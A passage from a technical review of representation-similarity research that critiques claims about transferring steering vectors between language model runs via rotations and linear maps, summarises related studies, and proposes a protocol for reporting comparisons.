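where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small movement in each direction. Replacing *v* with −*v* changes nothing. A perfectly inverted vector would therefore have a ratio of about 1, the same as a perfect transfer.

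A vector that lands in an unrelated direction can easily have a ratio above 1. Suppose a two-dimensional model has sensitivities of 1 and 9 along its axes, and its steering vector lies along the first. If a second run is rotated by a half turn, the unchanged vector points opposite to that run's own steering vector, and the ratio is 1. If the rotation is a quarter turn, the vector lies along the more sensitive axis, and the ratio is 9. If the rotation is random and the dose small, the expected ratio is the average sensitivity over all directions divided by the sensitivity along *v*. McCann's ratios would then mean that the three vectors lie in directions where Pythia is less sensitive than average. This is plausible, because a model has to be robust to movement along directions in which its activations normally vary a lot.

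A uniformly random rotation also makes inversion very unlikely. The cosine between a vector and its rotated copy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.044 at width 512. Inversion needs a cosine of −1. If *R* reversed every direction, its distance from the identity would be 45.3, but the Pythia rotations average 31.99. McCann's two claims about Pythia, that the rotations are random and that steering is inverted, therefore contradict each other. Under a random rotation, the unchanged vector would push slightly in the right direction about half the time and slightly in the wrong direction the other half, with much larger side effects.

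### Did McCann test the rotated vectors?

The abstract of McCann's paper says that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between independently trained models, but the paper's results include only unrotated vectors. The paper later lists successful transfer after rotation as a prediction and calls it "confirmed qualitatively" on the evidence that transfer failed without rotation. That failure can't confirm the prediction, because unrotated vectors would also fail if the two runs had learned entirely different features. *Features of SAEs are universal* still lists an improvement from rotating the vectors among its predictions.

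Anyone who runs the test has to apply the rotation in the right direction. McCann fits *R* so that the other run's activations, multiplied by *R*, match the reference run's. A steering vector from the reference run goes the other way, so it needs *Rᵀ*:

$$v_{\text{other}} = v_{\text{ref}}\,R^{\top}$$

If *R* is random, using it by mistake would give a vector nearly orthogonal to the correct one. In the quarter-turn example, it would give exactly the opposite of the correct vector.

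### Maps fitted on output matrices

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. They used least squares to fit a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to the other's, using 100,000 tokens and no hidden activations, and then applied the map to the steering vector.

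Lee and colleagues used vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to steer the 8B version on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and myopic choices. They measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases, the transferred vectors followed a similar trend to the 8B model's own vectors as the steering strength changed. For GPT-2, they subtracted toxicity vectors while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Transferred vectors usually reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own. The comparisons include unsteered models but no random vectors or deliberately mismatched maps, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on fitting the right map.

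Lee and colleagues' method should work best for vectors that promote particular words, because adding a token's unembedding vector to the stream directly raises that token's score. McCann's shared runs have identical output matrices, so the method's natural map between them does not change any direction that those matrices use. Using the method there would therefore be close to adding seed 0's vectors unchanged, which worked for depth but not for the more internal signals.

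A map fitted on unembeddings is also correct for activations only if the models differ by a rotation. If a feature's activations are twice as large in one model and its unembedding weights are half as large, the steering vector should double, but the map would halve it. Murphy and Brostow (2026) derive this rule for any change of basis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*.

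Their own method also accounts for the hidden layers. For each word, they calculate the direction at a given layer that most raises the word's score at that position or later, averaged over many texts. They then fit a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and test it on 300 others. Across pairs of language models from different families, the rotated vectors had 92 per cent of the steering effect of vectors carried by an unrestricted linear map. This is good evidence that a rotation captures most of what a linear map can carry for such vectors, but the rotated vectors may not work 92 per cent as well as the receiving model's own. Murphy and Brostow build their vectors from effects on the output, so the result may not extend to vectors built from differences of means.

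### Maps fitted on activations

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, directly tested steering vectors made from differences in mean activation between English and another European language. They fitted linear maps with an offset between the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using activations on ordinary web text. They checked whether replies to 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, were in the target language. Without steering, at most 1 per cent of replies were.

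| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The German vector carries over almost perfectly in both directions, and the Czech vector hardly at all. For French, the transferred vector worked far better in the 9B model than the model's own vector, which shows that a model's own vector can be a poor standard for judging transfer. Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. This is probably because the fit learns little about directions that are rare in its data, which is also a problem for Procrustes fits. Transferred vectors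 did worse in a further experiment on following instructions, and the researchers suspect this is because the map was fitted without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a direction in a smaller model associated with harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They carried it to a larger model through a linear map fitted only on harmless requests, then added or subtracted it and measured the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points. This measure can distinguish a reversed effect from an unrelated one.

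| Larger model | Own direction added | Transferred direction added | Transferred direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.88 | +76.01 | not tested |
| Ministral-3-14B | +7.38 | +3.62 | −7.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +76.82 | +27.50 | −35.15 |

All the effects of the transferred directions have the expected sign, whereas random directions changed the rates by at most 1.63 points. The sizes are harder to interpret, partly because the researchers chose the dose for each direction separately. In Llama-3.1-70B, a control direction computed from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points, more than the transferred direction did, so the increase in that model may not depend on transferring the right direction. The reduction in the same model also ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on which AI model judged the calls.

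These studies fitted general linear maps, which can stretch as well as rotate. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of mapping labelled SAE features from one language model into others, and found that orthogonal Procrustes worked best for both finding and steering concepts. This supports using a rotation, although their map connects SAE features to a model's activations rather than one residual stream to another.

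### A test on two seeds

All of these experiments transferred vectors between different models, which is probably harder than transferring them between seeds of one model. A direct test on Pythia would fit *R* on ordinary text and build the same sentiment vector separately in two runs. Before any steering, the cosine between the second run's own vector and the rotated one from the first run should be close to 1. The test would then add each of the following vectors to the second run, at the same length, and measure the change in the score gap between positive and negative words:

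| Vector added to the second run | Prediction if the runs differ by a random rotation |
|---|---|
| Its own vector | full effect |
| The first run's vector, unchanged | close to zero, with either sign |
| The first run's vector, multiplied by *Rᵀ* | close to the full effect |
| The first run's vector, multiplied by a rotation fitted to mismatched inputs | close to zero |

Subtracting each vector should reverse the change, at least at low steering strengths. If the unchanged vector consistently moved the gap in the wrong direction across many pairs of runs, McCann's label would be right and the rotations could not be uniformly random.

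## When can two models be said to have learned the same representation?

"The same representation" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. McCann's shared bracket runs have nearly the same outputs, and their hidden activations probably have similar geometry. But removing a component from one run doesn't reliably have the same effect as removing its counterpart from another, so the runs may well compute those outputs differently.

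| Claim | Test that supports it | Differences the test misses | Effect of sharing the input and output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | output probabilities agree on new inputs | everything inside the model | little visible effect in the bracket runs |
| Same information up to a linear map | a fitted linear map predicts one run's activations from the other's | how strongly each run stores a feature, and whether it uses it | guarantees a match at the input and helps at the last site |
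| Same geometry up to a rotation | a fitted rotation predicts them almost as well | rare features, and which components wrote them | removes the need for a rotation at the input only |
| Same individual features | matched features fire on the same inputs | which components compute the features | fixes the directions that the shared matrices write or read |
| Same mechanism | removing or replacing matched parts has the same effect | differences that the chosen interventions don't reach | no guarantee |

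### Same outputs

Three of the four pairs of independent runs met McCann's threshold for matching behaviour, the same as in the shared cohort, so sharing the matrices made little difference to how well the outputs agreed. Outputs from Pythia models trained with different seeds agree less well, so even the first claim, that the models' behaviour matches, is only approximate for them.

If two models had exactly equal outputs, a linear map would relate their final hidden states, but nearly equal outputs do not guarantee this. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output probabilities have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence but whose representations are related by a nonlinear transformation. Closely matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that two models have similar representations, even at the last layer.

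### Same information up to a linear map

A linear map can stretch directions, so it would match two runs perfectly even if one stored nesting depth at a hundredth of the other's scale. Reading the depth in that run would take weights 100 times as large, and a little noise would drown it out, so the information would be less usable there even though both runs contain it.

A linear map can also work well between models that know very different things. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted linear maps with an offset from one language model's final hidden states to another's. They passed the mapped states through the second model's unchanged output matrix and tested the combination on 100 multiple-choice, exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark.

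| Final states from | Output matrix from | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 58 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 270M | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 270M | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 48 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 21 |

The score depends mainly on which model supplied the states. Guessing would get about 25 questions right, and Gemma alone does no better, but its output matrix gets 68 right when it receives Qwen's states. The two models haven't learned the same things, but they share a way of arranging final states so that a matrix can turn them into tokens. Gorbett and Jana likewise describe the effect as a property of the output space, not evidence of shared reasoning.

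They also tried hidden layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through Qwen and Llama, and no combination got any questions right. They conclude that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers, but I don't think the experiment supports this. As they describe it, the mapped state goes straight to the output matrix and skips the layers that would normally process it. The receiving model's own mid-layer states might also score zero under those conditions, so the test needs them as a control. Also, Chen and colleagues' steering vectors did transfer through linear maps between hidden layers.

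### Same geometry up to a rotation

The broadest comparison of different kinds of fit comes from vision. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of image networks from different random seeds and used three kinds of fit to predict one network's activations from the other's. An unrestricted linear fit measures shared information, a Procrustes fit measures shared geometry, and a reordering of the neurons measures whether individual neurons respond alike. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the inputs, scoring on the rest, and repeating until each fifth had been the test set.

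The Procrustes fit did nearly as well as the linear one in four convolutional networks, vision transformers, and different seeds of the language model Pythia-160m, while reorderings did worse. This is good evidence that a rotation captures most of what any linear map can between two seeds. It supports McCann's choice of rotations, although McCann's scores don't include the linear comparison.

In the convolutional networks, individual neurons also matched better than arbitrary directions would. Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network's activations before searching for the best reordering. This lowered the score in most layers, to about a third of the original in the most affected one. In vision transformers, the rotation made no difference. These results fit the symmetries of the two architectures. The vision transformer's activations came from its residual stream, which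 has no built-in axes, whereas a convolutional network applies its nonlinearity to each channel separately. The audit didn't run this test on Pythia, where it could have shown whether Adam ties features to the same axes in different runs.

The timing of agreement in the audit also limits what similar geometry can show. In the image networks, most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy stopped improving. In Pythia-160m, it peaked after about 8 to 10 billion training tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the model kept improving up to 300 billion. Similar inputs and the same architecture may therefore produce much of the similarity, whatever solution the networks eventually reach. Shared embeddings add to this concern because they give the bracket runs identical input geometry, which skip connections carry forward even through untrained blocks.

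The audit also compared ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with inverted colours. Early layers were about as similar across networks as on unaltered images, but deeper layers were less similar, especially on the sets where accuracy was low. Two runs with similar geometry on ordinary inputs can therefore differ on unusual ones.

Small, consistent differences between networks also remain after rotation. Truong and Phan found that their five digit-recognition networks still differed by about 13 per cent in their scores after a Procrustes fit, and tested whether those differences could identify a network. They rotated one network's output layer to fit a second network's activations and recorded the average scores it gave to images of each digit, first with 1,000 images and then with 1,000 others. They then checked whether the two sets of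 averages from the same output layer were closer to each other than to those from the other three candidates. They identified the right network in all 20 ordered pairs, where guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. When they used only each network's accuracy on each digit, they did no better than guessing.

The differences were small. Before Truong and Phan subtracted the pattern shared by all the candidates, the closest wrong candidate had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the right one. The same rotated output layer produced both sets of averages, so the result only shows that these layers differ consistently from one another. Truong and Phan tested only whether a network's signature can be detected, which they distinguish from moving it into another network and from showing that it continues to affect behaviour there.

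### Same individual features

Two runs can have similar geometry but differ in rare features. A feature that fires on one position in 1,000 with a strength of 1 adds about 0.001 to the variance. If the total variance is 1, run B could lack ten such features and a rotation could still explain 99 per cent of the variance.

Conversely, the same features can fire on the same inputs in two runs even though no linear map turns one run's activations into the other's. Suppose three features share a two-dimensional space, at most one fires at a time, and an input with no active feature sits at zero. Run A represents the features as unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B represents them as unit vectors at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. Run A's vectors add up to zero, so they still add up to zero after any linear map, but run B's add up to (0, 1). The five claims become more detailed further down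 the table, but two runs can therefore satisfy a lower one without satisfying all those above it.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that real models may be in a similar position. They suggest that each input has a small set of attributes that all models share, but that each model has its own directions and strengths for them. They prove that, when noise and overlap between directions are small, models can match on which inputs are close neighbours but differ in overall geometry. They trained SAEs on a range of models and found that the sparse features were often better aligned across text and image models than the original activations were. This supports the idea of shared attributes, but their measures compare relations between inputs and don't match features one by one.

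McCann argues that features are shared as "rotation-equivalence classes", meaning that two seeds have the same features if some rotation makes their feature directions match. This definition is reasonable, but it needs to be tested on the features themselves, because a rotation that aligns the activations as a whole could still fail to align rare features. Firing correlations in Pythia average only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation, which is not yet enough to establish that the features match.

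### Same mechanism

Two runs can compute identical activations at a site in different ways. Suppose one head in run A writes the depth by adding (2, 0) to the stream, while two heads in run B add (1, 0) each. The stream after the layer is the same in both runs, so every comparison of activations there gives a perfect score. But removing one of these heads erases the depth in run A and only halves it in run B.

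McCann tested for this kind of difference by replacing each component's output with its average and measuring how much the loss rose. The bracket model has ten components: eight heads and two MLPs. McCann used seed 0 to predict the effects in the other shared runs, after aligning their weights with seed 0's. The predictions correlated almost perfectly with seed 0's own measured effects, so in practice the test compares the effects in two runs.

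| Pair of shared runs | Correlation of component effects |
|---|---|
| Seed 0 and seed 1 | 0.69 |
| Seed 0 and seed 2 | 0.54 |
| Seed 0 and seed 3 | 0.63 |
| Seed 0 and seed 4 | 0.52 |

McCann had set a pass mark of 0.99. (The paper lists these figures under two headings, causal and predictive, but explains that they are a single measurement.)

A rotation of the stream can't explain these low correlations. If a head writes *h* and its average output is *h̄*, replacing *h* with *h̄* changes the stream by *h̄* − *h*. In a rotated copy of the model, the change is (*h̄* − *h*)*R*, which has the same effect on the copy's later layers, so the loss rises by the same amount. Two rotated copies would therefore have a correlation of 1 without fitting a rotation. McCann predicts that removing components will transfer less well than tools based on activations, but it would transfer perfectly if the runs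 were rotated copies of each other.

The result could still come from pairing the wrong heads. McCann's search pairs heads by their weights, and the two nearly unused heads in the second block have weights as large as those of working heads. One wrong pair can greatly change the correlation because heads differ so much in their effect on the loss. Removing the depth-counting head in seed 0 raises the loss by 23, while removing some others barely changes it. Suppose four components have effects of 23, 6, 1 and 0 in both runs, but the search swaps the first two. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.15, although the two runs work identically.

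One could check this by pairing heads according to what they attend to and which of the three tasks gets worse without them. The resulting correlation should be compared with those from all 576 ways to pair the heads within each block. If a sensible pairing still gave about 0.6, the runs would probably divide the work differently. A correlation near 1 wouldn't show that they divide it the same way, because two heads with different jobs can raise the average loss by the same amount. Comparing which strings each run gets wrong after losing a component would be a better test. McCann doesn't report these correlations for the independent runs, so it is unknown whether sharing the matrices made the components' effects more alike.

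Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that one model can use another's rotated activations. They gave a model trained only on English a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activations at the country's name. They then rotated these activations and put them into a model trained on another language, replacing its activations at the name of a different country. They counted the intervention as a success if it made the second model more likely to predict the inserted country's capital.

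| States inserted | Success rate across five languages |
|---|---|
| The receiving model's own states for the inserted country | 76 to 98 per cent |
| English model's states, rotated | 66 to 85 per cent |
| Random noise with the English states' mean and covariance | about 50 per cent |
| English model's states, not rotated | below 50 per cent |

Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotations on whole sentences, not on countries and capitals, which makes the result more convincing. However, they counted a success whenever the inserted country's capital became more likely, even if it did not become the model's answer. They also chose the starting layer for each language to give a strong effect, and replaced the state at every layer from there on. The receiving model's later layers therefore did not have to compute the state at that position, only to pass on and read the inserted one. The experiment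 shows that the two models store facts about countries in compatible ways, but not that they compute them in the same way.

### Are rotated models the same?

Rotating a model's activations preserves the distances and angles between them, and a linear readout can still extract the same information with weights of the same overall size. A linear classifier trained from scratch would do equally well on either set of activations if its training doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The case for calling the representations the same is stronger when one rotation applies to the entire residual stream, because the rotated copy of the model then behaves identically to the original, even when the same component is removed from both. It would be strange to say that such a copy had learned something different.

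The case against calling two representations the same when they differ by a rotation depends partly on how one wants to use the models. Steering vectors, SAEs and weight edits made for one model must be converted before they work on the other, so the models aren't interchangeable in practice. Also, the neurons inside an MLP can't be rotated freely without changing what the model computes, so two runs whose neurons match only after a rotation are not equivalent.

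The more serious objection is that McCann hasn't shown that the runs are rotated copies, because he fitted a separate rotation at each site. I would call two runs "the same up to rotation" only if one rotation worked at every site and if matched components had the same effects. Otherwise it is more accurate to say they have similar geometry at the sites measured.

### How much agreement do shuffled data produce?

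Two models can appear to agree because they processed the same sentences, regardless of what they learned about them. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found this when comparing four transformers and Mamba, a language model with no attention layers. They wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, such as questions, logical reasoning and code, and tested whether the models agreed on which categories were similar.

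The average correlation was 0.91, but it fell to 0.81 without code and foreign-language text, which every model placed far from everything else. When Gabriel and colleagues shuffled the category labels, the average correlation was still 0.63, and about one shuffle in 20 gave a correlation at least as high as the real categories did. Random groups of texts differ in simple properties such as word length and rarity, and all the models respond to these.

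Comparing individual texts gave a much clearer result. The models' distances between texts correlated at 0.64 in the final layer, and shuffling the texts in one model reduced the correlation to about zero. A second set of 200 texts gave 0.65. The models therefore represent the texts similarly, but the similarity has little to do with the categories that first seemed to explain it.

Shuffling also exposes scores that are high for purely mathematical reasons. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure of similarity that rotations don't affect:

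$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

If *X* and *Y* hold *n* unrelated random vectors of width *d*, each spread equally in all directions, CKA is approximately *d*/(*n* + *d* + 1) instead of zero. At width 512, this gives 0.67 for 256 inputs and 0.008 for 65,536. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for any fixed number of inputs, widening the networks pushes the score towards 1 whatever their true similarity. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the inputs. Zhou and colleagues' language models had an average CKA of 0.78 on translated sentences and 0.17 on mismatched ones, so only a small part of their similarity could have come from this effect.

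Different baselines rule out different explanations:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Match each input in one run with a different input in the other | the number of inputs and the width of the model produce the score |
| Put the inputs into random groups, the same ones for both runs | any grouping of these inputs would give similar agreement |
| Use Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance | the tool would work on any data with the same overall spread |
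| Rotate one run at random before matching neurons | neurons match no better than arbitrary directions |
| Compare untrained runs with the same shared matrices | the similarity was there before training |

### A protocol for reporting comparisons

A study that compares two runs could avoid most of these problems by reporting five things.

1. **What the runs shared.** This includes the embedding, output matrices, position vectors, starting weights, training data and its order, as well as any random seed used to train SAEs. The study should also say how many runs are independent. Truong and Phan's 20 pairs came from only five networks, so they shuffled the five labels together, which can't give a p-value below 1/120. Treating the pairs as 20 independent guesses would have given a p-value of less than one in a trillion.

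2. **Separate scores for shared and interior parts.** The weight score should cover only the matrices inside the blocks, and the study should list activation scores separately for the input, the hidden sites and the last site.

3. **Results before and after alignment, on new data.** Researchers should fit everything on one set of sequences and score it on another, including means and any reduction in the number of dimensions. Gabriel and colleagues found that reducing the dimensions with all their texts, instead of only the training texts, raised accuracy by up to 0.019. It also helps to test unfamiliar kinds of input. Their rotations matched 90 per cent of commands and lists to the same text in another model, but only 30 per cent of mathematical expressions, where guessing would match 10 per cent. Reporting linear, rotational and reordering fits together shows how much each restriction costs.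 The study should also say how it paired the layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, predicted each layer of one language model better from a band of neighbouring layers in another than from a single layer at the same relative depth. Pairing equal depths is safer for two seeds of one architecture, but it is still an assumption.

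4. **Baselines next to every score.** The noise or shuffled data should go through the same fitting procedure as the real activations.

5. **The effects of interventions.** Removing matched components tests whether the runs divide the work in the same way, and inserting rotated activations tests whether one run can use the other's information. Both need a ceiling from the run's own activations and a comparison with mismatched inputs. Researchers should compare the effects on each input, because averages can agree when the models fail on different ones.
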